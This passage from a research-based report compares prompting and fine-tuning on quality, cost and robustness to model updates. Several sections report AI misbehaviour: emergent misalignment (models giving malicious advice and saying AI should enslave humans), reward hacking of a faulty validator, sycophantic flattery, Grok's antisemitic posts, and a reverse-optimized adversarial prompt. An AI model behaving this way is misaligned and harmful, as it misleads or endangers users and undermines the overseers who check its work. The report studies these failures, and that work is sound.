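where σ_Δ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. In one HotpotQA run, with 100 examples and nine prompts, this came to 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on new questions. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of instructions, did worse. One of its edits raised Qwen's validation score from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. A team therefore needs a second set of examples that the optimizer never uses, and should quote only the score on that set.

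GEPA can also fail when it has few model calls or a bad starting prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that with 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the original five-word prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school arithmetic, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. A rival optimizer that sometimes restarts from a random point reached 87.6% from the same prompt, so a much better prompt existed and GEPA's search failed to find it.

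*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares prompt optimizers with preference tuning, a form of fine-tuning, on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same starting models, test questions and metrics. The paper's own optimizer builds a pool of 100 prompts with little compute, then runs the full validation on only 20 of them. One or the other of its two versions had the top score in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. This supports using prompts on small models, although preference tuning is not the strongest fine-tuning method to compare against on tasks with right and wrong answers, because reinforcement learning can use the correctness score directly.

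### Steering a model towards a concept

Style and subject matter are harder to score than maths. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers, including prompting, fine-tuning and methods that edit activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One of these editing methods uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. A researcher finds a feature that seems to represent the concept and amplifies it while the model writes.

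A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent answer about the right concept that ignores the user's question gets 0, so a method can't score well just by repeating the concept.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, followed by LoReFT, which learns a small edit to the activations, at 0.741. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, LoRA 0.615 and the sparse autoencoders 0.165. The full fine-tuning score comes from Gemma-2-2B alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Prompting and LoReFT were nearly tied on Gemma-2-2B, but prompting was clearly ahead on the larger Gemma-2-9B, perhaps because the larger model was better at following instructions.

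Sparse autoencoders may have been scored too low. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to choose which features to amplify, and came close to LoRA's result. But prompting had beaten LoRA comfortably, so prompting still leads.

### Where fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning can work better than prompting when a standard depends on expert judgement. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had language models rate how innovative app updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were. Their prompts used criteria that experts had checked, but models fine-tuned on expert labels still scored highest, even with small training sets. Further prompt engineering added little. Fine-tuning also reduced the differences between models.

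These models produced ratings, not text, so the result doesn't directly apply to a travel assistant's itineraries. It may apply to the assistant's judge models, which also give verdicts. If a judge's verdicts on what counts as a visa warning keep differing from those of the team's experts, the team could try fine-tuning the judge on the experts' verdicts without changing the assistant.

Fine-tuning also does well on some specialised formats. *VeriInteresting* (2026) tested models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It compared each fine-tuned model with its base model under the best prompt found for it, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison with a plain prompt. On one benchmark, good prompts greatly improved some of the base models, while fine-tuning improved one model family more consistently and another very little. The second family improved substantially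 on another benchmark, possibly because its training data resembled the test. Strong results on the benchmark a model was fine-tuned for may not carry over to others.

Fine-tuning also did better on mathematics. GRPO's lead on AIME-2025 was small, but *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) later reported a rise in accuracy on competition-style problems from 20.0% to 47.2%, almost entirely from changes to the weights. The starting model was unusually poor at following instructions, which put prompts at a disadvantage.

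These cases fit Petrov and colleagues' finding that a prompt can't add a missing skill. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should help most with small models and with languages that are rare in a model's training data. If a current model breaks the travel assistant's rules, the cause is more likely to be an unclear prompt or too many rules at once than a missing skill.

### Using both

Tiwari and colleagues alternated between optimizing prompts and fine-tuning. In each cycle, GEPA finds four or eight good prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times, with each group of answers split equally among the prompts. The next cycle starts with the new weights.

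The team, which included GEPA's lead author, fitted a curve to each method's validation scores to estimate where it would level off. The combination reached 47.4% on predicting the output of programs, against 43.0% for reinforcement learning alone. It reached 49.2% against 46.4% on maths, and 25.0% against 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. It also matched reinforcement learning's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. The team concluded that prompt changes alone can't usually match what weight changes achieve. GEPA's first results suggested a more favourable view of prompts, but reinforcement learning ran for much longer in these experiments.

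On the hard version of HoVer, the final weights with the final prompts scored 21.2%. The final weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, and the original weights with the final prompts scored 10.6%. The final weights had been trained alongside the optimized prompts, so testing them with the original prompt doesn't measure the value of fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning alone scored higher than 11.6% on this task.

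The combination also gets around a weakness of GRPO. If every answer in a group scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. Tiwari and colleagues showed this with a graph path-finding puzzle that the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning alone made no visible progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, the score began to rise around step 50. The feedback described where each path had failed, and the resulting prompts led to a few correct answers that training could reinforce.

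*P^2O* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from joint training. On two years of the AIME maths competition, its combination of GEPA prompts and reinforcement learning beat GRPO by 21.5 and 11.0 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the margins are uncertain, but both favour joint training, as do the other results. The prompts probably didn't just leak answers, because GEPA saw fewer than 300 of the hard training problems and kept only changes that also helped on a separate set.

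The wording of the prompt used during fine-tuning also affects performance. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) generated paraphrases of the training prompt and picked the one that worked best with the model before it learned the task. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average performance over a series of tasks by 0.5 to 2 points compared with a fixed, human-written prompt. Picking the worst paraphrase lowered average performance.

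A team that combines the methods should run the prompt optimizer again after fine-tuning, or at least retest a plain prompt, because its old prompt may not suit the new weights. *VeriInteresting* found that the best prompts for a base model often made its fine-tuned version perform worse. Fine-tuning had taught the models to write code directly, and prompts that asked for intermediate steps interfered with that.

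### Side effects of changing the weights

Every task shares the same weights, so training on one can affect the others. A common measure of the overall change is the KL divergence, the average of

log p_θ′(y | s, x) − log p_θ(y | s, x)

over outputs that the fine-tuned model produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically. At equal scores, Tiwari and colleagues measured up to 70% less divergence from the base model when prompts carried part of the improvement.

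Large changes to a model can make it harder to train again. In a second round of training, on the hard version of HoVer, a model already trained on maths with reinforcement learning fell to about 0% accuracy within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained with both methods learned the second task almost as well as a fresh base model. A team that expects its quality standard to change should therefore keep the original weights and start each new round from them.

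Fine-tuning can also have side effects unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind it.

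*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It occurred in models with as few as half a billion weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause it, so a small adapter can change behaviour very broadly.

Harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. This risk is more relevant to a travel assistant, which few developers would train on insecure code. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) trained models on ordinary instruction data, and the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from about 5% to about 30%. Both the model and its safeguards are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The mechanism is still plausible,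 because a few thousand examples of helpful compliance contain no cases where the model should refuse.

Researchers have found simple ways to limit the damage. OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a misaligned model's behaviour. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is in use, which greatly reduced unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmless data. Neither remedy rules out other changes, so a team that fine-tunes its assistant needs to test refusals and general conduct as well as visas and word counts.

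Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit a faulty validator. If the visa validator checks only that foreign trips come with a warning, a model can get full marks by adding a warning to every itinerary. Prompt optimizers can exploit the same loophole, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that did not change the model's weights.

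### Side effects of changing the prompt

A prompt can also cause trouble far beyond its purpose. In July 2025, two months after the unreviewed edit that Dingler describes, xAI's Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, an update had brought back old instructions, including a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok was also instructed to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours, and xAI said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

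None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content could easily have approved them. xAI had to test the instructions in different combinations to find the ones responsible.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can also make the output worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at maths. The resulting prompt included the facts that honey never spoils, that the Nile is very long and that some mammals sleep with one eye open. It also included an instruction to give the answer in a fixed format, with a placeholder marking where it should go. With this combination of trivia and formatting, the model usually copied the placeholder instead of filling it in, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

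Long prompts full of examples can also produce a version of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) put dozens or hundreds of examples of harmful advice on a narrow topic into prompts, and some models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Unlike fine-tuning, this leaves the weights unchanged, and the behaviour stops when the examples are removed.

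### Inspecting and undoing a change

A team can read a prompt before using it, and sometimes that is enough to catch a problem. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then to 195 after a second round of tasks. Much of the new text was lessons named after individual training tasks, with details that applied only to those tasks. Anyone reading the prompt could see this, and it fits with the prompt's poor results on new tasks. If an adapter had memorised the same details, a team could have discovered this only by testing it.

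As the Grok incident shows, the effects of a prompt can be hard to predict from reading it. A system prompt with 195 lines is easy to read, but the effect of one line may depend on another. A team can still delete half of the lines, rerun the tests and narrow down the cause of a fault within hours. To find which training examples caused a fault in a fine-tuned model, the team would usually have to retrain the model several times with different parts of the data removed.

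In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o's weights that made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. The company first edited the system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A small team could switch back faster, because much of that time was spent safely moving a service with hundreds of millions of users.

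A team that has kept an old version can easily restore it. If the team fine-tuned with an adapter, it only has to stop loading the adapter, and the base model behaves as before. Removing a single trained habit is much harder. The travel assistant might have learned from its adapter to write short itineraries, to warn about visas and, by accident, to recommend the same hotel chain to everyone. Switching the adapter off removes all three habits. To remove only the hotel habit, the team can train again with better data or add a sentence about hotels to the system prompt, though the model may not follow it. If the habit came from a line in the prompt instead, the team could delete that line.

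## How much expert time does each approach take?

Both prompting and fine-tuning require a team to state its quality standard, write rules, label some examples, judge outputs, and repeat part of this work when the base model changes. A label is a person's verdict on an example, or the answer the model should have given. Fine-tuning usually needs many more labels, plus an engineer to run the training. Few studies record expert hours for both methods on the same task, so most of the evidence comes from studies that timed only one method.

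| Work | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the standard | Needed | Needed |
| Labelling a test set | Needed | Needed |
| Writing rules | The main task | Guidelines for the people who label |
| Labelling training examples | Few or none | Dozens to thousands |
| Training | None | Cheap computing and an engineer's time |
| Judging outputs | Needed | Needed |
| After a model change | Retest and edit the prompt | Retrain and retest |

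### Work that both approaches share

Someone has to decide what counts as a visa warning before anyone can write a rule about visas or label an itinerary. To rate app updates, Nowak and colleagues first identified the features that make an update innovative and had domain experts check the list. Both their prompts and their fine-tuned models depended on that step.

Developers often can't write evaluation criteria alone. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that drafted its own criteria for a teaching-related system, found them too generic, and couldn't supply the missing detail. Having experts rate every output would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team turned to a judge model to apply the experts' criteria.

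The same written rules can also serve both prompting and fine-tuning. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people and GPT-5.2 as labellers of hate speech in TikTok comments. The model's prompt repeated the human labellers' guidelines word for word. A team that writes careful labelling guidelines for fine-tuning has therefore already written much of a prompt.

Both approaches need a test set, and preparing it often takes more expert time than any other work they share. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues, 2026), a hospital team used GPT-4 Turbo to find patients with an allergic disease of the oesophagus. Prompt engineering took 15 to 20 hours, and refining the prompt took another 20. To check the results, a clinician reviewed 300 patients' records by hand. The team estimates that this kind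 of review takes 15 to 20 minutes per record, so 300 records would take 75 to 100 hours, two to three times as long as the work on the prompt.

The team used 200 of those records to develop the prompt and kept 100 for the final test. On those 100, the model found 75% of the patients with the disease, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 61% to 89%. Halving its width would take about four times as many records, or 100 to 133 hours of review. The same calculation applies to a fine-tuned model.

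Much of the remaining work would also have taken about as long with either method. The hospital team spent about 40 hours extracting the records and 10 to 15 hours on each of infrastructure, batch processing and evaluation software. A team that plans only for the time to write the prompt will badly underestimate the hours the project needs.

### An expert's 20 hours on one prompt

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff et al., 2024) records in detail how one person wrote a prompt by hand. Schulhoff, who had already written a popular guide to prompting, tried to get GPT-4 to detect "entrapment" in posts from an online forum about suicide. Entrapment is the feeling of being unable to escape an unbearable situation, and it helps predict a suicidal crisis. Two trained people had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff received 121 of them and a short description of the concept, and the other 100 became the test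 set.

The work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. The model offered mental health advice instead of a label until Schulhoff switched to another version of GPT-4. He spent 32 of the steps trying prompting techniques, such as adding labelled examples with explanations.

He measured progress with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that express entrapment, and recall is the share of posts expressing entrapment that the model flags. The first technique he evaluated scored 0.40. The best prompt reached 0.53, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38, so about 62% of the posts the model flagged were false alarms.

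Some of the improvements made little sense. Schulhoff had accidentally pasted a professor's email into the prompt twice. Removing the duplicate lowered the score to 0.45, and so did changing the names in the email. The same prompt's score could also vary by 0.04 between runs, so he may have spent some of the 47 steps reacting to noise.

The prompt engineer also spent some of the time on the wrong goal. The model was flagging too many posts, so he told it to count only explicit statements of entrapment. Clinical experts who had read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. Missing someone at risk may also be worse than raising a false alarm, whereas F1 weights precision and recall equally. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that prompt engineers need regular contact with domain experts, and in this case a short conversation with a clinician might have saved hours.

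Finally, Schulhoff tried DSPy, a toolkit that includes prompt optimizers. After 16 iterations, its best prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts, well above his own prompts on the same posts. His earlier 0.53 isn't directly comparable because it came from the development posts. The optimizer ran on a different version of GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. Schulhoff told Latent Space, an AI podcast, that DSPy had beaten his 20 hours of work in 10 minutes.

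Those 10 minutes don't include labelling the posts, and the optimizer needed labels to score its attempts. GEPA and similar tools also save writing time, but they still need examples and validators. In 2024, the programmer Simon Willison responded to an article that advised people to "just" develop a scoring metric and let the model do the rest. He considered developing the metric one of the hardest problems in generative AI.

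### Prompts by people without machine-learning training

Having domain experts write the prompt could save a team time, since they know the standard best, but they tend to make predictable mistakes. The lab study in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people who were not AI experts judged a prompt from a single trial and expected the model to take instructions as a person would.

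*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits outside the lab. The study covered 87 people who worked in higher education and took an online course that included prompt engineering. They built 214 chatbots from a template with slots for the chatbot's role, audience and other details. The 187 prompts with edits to the template all described what the chatbot should do, but 18% of them mentioned neither limitations nor ethics. Of all 214 prompts, only half contained a prohibition or limit that the participant had written, and 13% still had unfilled blanks.

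The educators also did little testing. The median participant held three test conversations, and only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision. The tests covered 91% of the ordinary ways that people later used the chatbots, but only 26% of the adversarial ones, such as trying to get a tutor to give away the answers. When chatbots gave away answers to users, 92% of the failures came from chatbots whose prompts already forbade it, and most of the educators who wrote those prompts had never tried to get the chatbot to break that rule.

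Among the 36 chatbots that reached users, those that were tested more didn't have fewer failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that the choice of tests matters more than their number. A travel agent testing the travel assistant would naturally ask for five days in Hanoi, but might not think to write "skip the visa stuff and just book it", which would be a more useful test.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also can't show how long the educators spent on their prompts, because the platform kept no history of edits.

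*Prompt Coach* (2026) found that professional software developers, too, often omitted constraints, unusual cases and context, though they communicated their intent clearly. After a 60-minute lesson with an AI tutor, their prompts' mean quality score rose from 63.0 to 71.7. The judge model had the same setup as the tutor's own evaluator, so the developers may partly have learned to write prompts that this evaluator scores highly. The scores also rate only the prompts, and higher-scoring prompts don't necessarily produce better outputs. Still, an hour is a short time to spend on training, and missing constraints are what make a prompt underspecified.

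### How long labelling takes

The time per label varies greatly between tasks. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (Dong, Delange and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing both methods. The task was to determine whether sentences in French hospital records showed that a patient had a given condition, such as diabetes. Medical specialists corrected answers generated by simple rules, taking 1.2 to 2.9 seconds per sentence. At that pace, one person could check all 12,119 sentences in 4 to 10 hours. The whole process, from building a dataset to refining the final model, took at least 8 hours.

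The fine-tuned model did best overall, with an F-score (similar to F1) above 0.94 for five of the six conditions. The prompted model was Mixtral-8×7B, an old open model that could run on the hospital's hardware, so a current model might match the fine-tuned one. For family history of cancer, where one status was very rare in the training data, handwritten rules scored 0.94 and the trained models scored 0.73. More labelling might have fixed this, but finding enough rare cases also takes time.

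An older study, *One Clinician Is All You Need* (2022), also found that fine-tuning took little expert time. A single clinician spent at most 15 hours labeling enough heart-scan reports to train a model that extracts 21 types of measurement.

Such labels are quick because the labeller only picks a category or marks a number. Comparing long pieces of writing takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds on average to choose the better of two answers. At that speed, 1,000 comparisons would take 116 hours. When people also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to only 455 seconds, and each comparison produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. The extra pairs are synthetic, so they may not be worth as much as separate human comparisons, but marking passages looks like a good use of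 an expert's time once they have read both answers.

It's also hard to know in advance how many labels a task will need. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) assumes that the number lies between 50 and 5,000. At six minutes per label, that is 5 to 500 hours. A team can label in batches and stop when the model is good enough, but in the study this took an average of five additional training runs. Predicting the number of labels from the model's behaviour before training reduced the average to about one.

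The extra runs require an engineer's attention more than money, because the computing is cheap. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) trained an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. The paper cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human label, so the labels for the same run would have cost $5,000 to $10,000.

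### How many labels a prompt can replace

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tried to measure the value of a prompt in labelled examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, in two ways. The first added a new output layer that learned to choose between categories. The second added a question to the text, such as "Based on the previous passage, can you marry a dead person in France?", and trained the model to fill in "yes" or "no".

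For each method, they plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. If n_H(q) is the number of examples the model needs to reach accuracy q without a prompt, and n_P(q) is the number with one, the prompt's average advantage is

(1 / (q₂ − q₁)) ∫ [n_H(q) − n_P(q)] dq

where the integral runs over the range of accuracies, from q₁ to q₂, that both methods reached. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 282 on RTE, a smaller test of the same kind. It was worth 752 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt was a handicap equivalent to losing 424 examples.

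At six minutes per label, 282 examples would take 28 hours, far longer than writing the question. But these numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the model had only 355 million weights. Both versions were also fine-tuned, so the experiment measures what a prompt adds to fine-tuning. It doesn't show how many examples a team needs to match a prompt given to a current model.

Models can also speed up labelling. In *Structured information extraction from scientific text with large language models* (2024), a person corrected a partly trained model's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. Each scientific abstract took 57% less time when the model had been trained on 300 examples than when it had been trained on only one example.

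Checking is harder to speed up than drafting. *Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models* (2024) recorded how long it took to extract medical facts from passages of 500 to 700 words. The first draft took people 63 minutes per passage and a prompted model about one. Experts then spent 31 minutes refining the human draft and 32 minutes refining the model's.

Labels cost much less if a team accepts them from a model without checking. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 5,000 human labels cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28. The human labellers were online workers paid £9 an hour, so the gap would have been wider with specialists. But the model's labels depend on how it interprets the guidelines, and another model trained on them can learn its mistakes, so an expert still has to check at least a sample.

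Fine-tuning can also start from written rules. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts read an AI agent's failed attempts at office tasks and wrote hints to prevent each type of mistake. Training then built the hints into the weights, so the agent no longer needed them in its prompt. A set of 24 hints took 7.6 hours, or about 19 minutes each. Writing a hint took only two of those minutes, and most of the rest went into reading failures and checking corrections. Someone improving a prompt by hand has to do the same reading and checking, so for tasks like this the two methods may take similar amounts of expert time.

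### A two-year cost example

Changing the base model adds work after the initial build. Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, argue that people have to repeat prompt engineering whenever the model changes, because the old prompt may no longer be the best one, but they don't measure how much work this takes. A fine-tuned model also needs more work, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, though the team can reuse its labels.

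Suppose the travel assistant runs for 24 months and its base model changes three times. The inputs below are all assumptions. The prompt takes 40 hours to build and 10 hours to update for each model change, for a total of 70 hours. Fine-tuning takes 100 hours of labeling (1,000 labels at 6 minutes each), 15 hours of engineering, and 25 hours per model change, for a total of 190 hours. The example leaves out the quality standard and the test set because they take the same time either way. The prompt saves 120 hours, or $12,000 at $100 an hour.

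The prompt also has a running cost, because the model processes it again with every request. Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, describe this trade-off with a simple measure of efficiency:

performance / (training cost + cost per request × number of requests)

One study compared small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones on tasks in Maltese. It estimated that training the least compute-intensive small model took about as much computing as 1,200 requests to Aya-101, the best prompted model overall. But most of that advantage came from the difference in size. The travel assistant uses the same base model either way, so fine-tuning saves only the computing needed to process the instructions.

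If input costs $1 per million tokens, a 3,000-token system prompt sent with a million requests a month costs $3,000 a month, or $72,000 over two years. If the fine-tuned model needs no system prompt and costs the same per token, fine-tuning is far cheaper, even though it takes more expert time.

Prompt caching can reverse this result. In most current language models, the computation for each token depends only on the tokens before it. So if every request starts with the same system prompt, the provider can store and reuse the results for that prompt, usually at a lower price. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the instructions cost $7,200 over two years.

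| Method | Expert hours | Expert time | Instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without caching | 70 | $7,000 | $72,000 | $79,000 |
| Prompt with caching | 70 | $7,000 | $7,200 | $14,200 |
| Fine-tuning | 190 | $19,000 | $0 | $19,000 |

With caching, the prompt is $4,800 cheaper than fine-tuning if every request uses the cache. If only a share h of requests does, the instructions cost $72,000 × (1 − 0.9h), and the prompt is cheaper only when h is above about 93%. An application that puts the date or the traveller's name at the top of the system prompt could lose most of the saving, because the cache can't reuse text that comes after a change. The developer should put the fixed instructions first and anything that varies after them.

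The result also depends on the number of labels. If 300 are enough, fine-tuning costs $12,000 and is cheaper than the cached prompt. The two methods cost the same at 520 labels. At 5,000 labels, fine-tuning costs $59,000, more than four times as much as the cached prompt but still less than the uncached one.

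## How often do prompts keep working after a model update?

A developer who sets aside 10 hours of prompt work for each model change is guessing how much of the old prompt will still work. The answer depends on how "work" is measured. Suppose an update raises the travel assistant's average satisfaction rate from 85% to 90%, but the assistant now leaves out half of its visa reminders, and the best rewritten prompt would have reached 94%. The old prompt still works as measured by average satisfaction, but it has regressed on visa reminders and scores four points below the best prompt for the new model. Researchers have used all three measures, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

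### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4, in percent.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| The same code, with extra text removed | 52 | 70 |
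| Answering Wikipedia questions as part of an agent | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Giving a yes-or-no answer in the required format | 99.5 | 0.5 |

In a well-known test, the prompt asked the model to think step by step about whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four, about the length of "[No]". The instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June. GPT-4's accuracy fell between the two months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

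Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version checked the possible divisors. On this evidence, GPT-4's behavior had changed, but it had not lost an ability.

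The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers, and they still show the drop. But these composites were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version of the model identified even numbers in its first written step, so the step-by-step instruction probably helped it on easy composites, a benefit the June version lost by ignoring the instruction.

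An application can break whether a model update removes an ability or only changes a habit, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. The difference matters to a developer mainly when fixing the problem, since rewording the prompt may bring a habit back. In the code test, for example, the prompt asked for code only, but in June GPT-4 added the marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and these stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, more programs passed in June than in March. The model had become better at programming, but a team that ran its output directly would have noticed mostly that it had become worse at following the format.

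Even GPT-4's drop from 99.5% to 0.5% came largely from capitalisation. In June, the model still put its answer in square brackets, but it kept capitalising the first letter. Some applications would have accepted "[Yes]", while others would have rejected every answer.

### An update can change which prompt is best

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts on five models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. The task was to label comments as toxic or non-toxic. One prompt gave a short instruction before the comment, another put the same instruction after it, a third described toxicity in detail, and the fourth included two labelled examples. Comparing each model with every later one gave ten pairs, or 80 comparisons across the four prompts and two datasets. Accuracy fell in 47 of these comparisons, including 33 where it fell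 by more than five points.

An update often helped one prompt and hurt another. When GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from its March to its June 2023 snapshot, the short prompt's accuracy on 1,000 comments from news sites and similar forums fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while that of the prompt with examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. The same alias had pointed to both snapshots, so some developers got this change without asking for it. With the next model, the detailed prompt fell from 92.8% to 73.3%, and the prompt with examples rose to 82.0%, becoming the most accurate.

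Accuracy on the 1,000 comments mostly measures how rarely a model wrongly flags a comment as toxic, because only 41 were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. The other dataset, 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, was better balanced, with 74 toxic examples. There, 90% of the regressions occurred on toxic discussions, so a moderator relying on the model would have missed more abuse.

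The averages also hid many changes. Across all updates, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Even when the average improved, at least one previously correct label nearly always became wrong. In one case, the detailed prompt gained 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the previously correct labels became wrong.

### Separating an update from chance

A model can pass a test item before an update and fail it afterwards even if the update changed nothing. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model passes item i, and suppose every pᵢ stays the same. If a team draws one output per item before the update and one after it, the expected share of items that pass and then fail is

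(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the travel assistant gives a visa warning 90% of the time for each of 100 foreign trips, both before and after the update. On average, nine trips will have a warning only before the update, and another nine only after it. If the assistant instead always warns for 90 of the trips and never for the other ten, no trip will switch. Both assistants have the same 90% satisfaction rate, so a developer can't work out from the rate alone how many apparent regressions to expect from chance.

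Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a public-opinion survey. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed between the March and June versions. Chance therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the change.

Ma and colleagues used a setting that makes the model choose the most likely token, which reduces random variation but doesn't always remove it. They also drew 20 outputs per item with more randomness to measure how consistent each model's answers were. In 63.8% of the regressions, all 20 outputs agreed, so most regressions were not borderline cases that came out wrong by chance.

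*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of updates to commercial models, used a more thorough method. It drew 50 outputs per item from each version and used a permutation test, which shuffles the outputs between versions to estimate how many items would appear to change by luck. It also cites earlier measurements on open models in which testing one output per item missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. Testing each item once can therefore miss real regressions as well as suggest false ones. For a test set of 100 items, the study's method requires 10,000 outputs across the two versions. That is manageable if a script checks them, but not if a travel agent has to read them all.

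### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on quality standards. They tested 60 requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. For each task, they wrote 20 prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements. Every requirement appeared in half of its task's prompts, so they could compare how well models met it when it was stated and when it was not.

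They ran these prompts on three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. For each possible update within a family, they measured how much the satisfaction rate changed for each prompt and requirement. Most rates improved or moved by less than one point, but 22.9% regressed.

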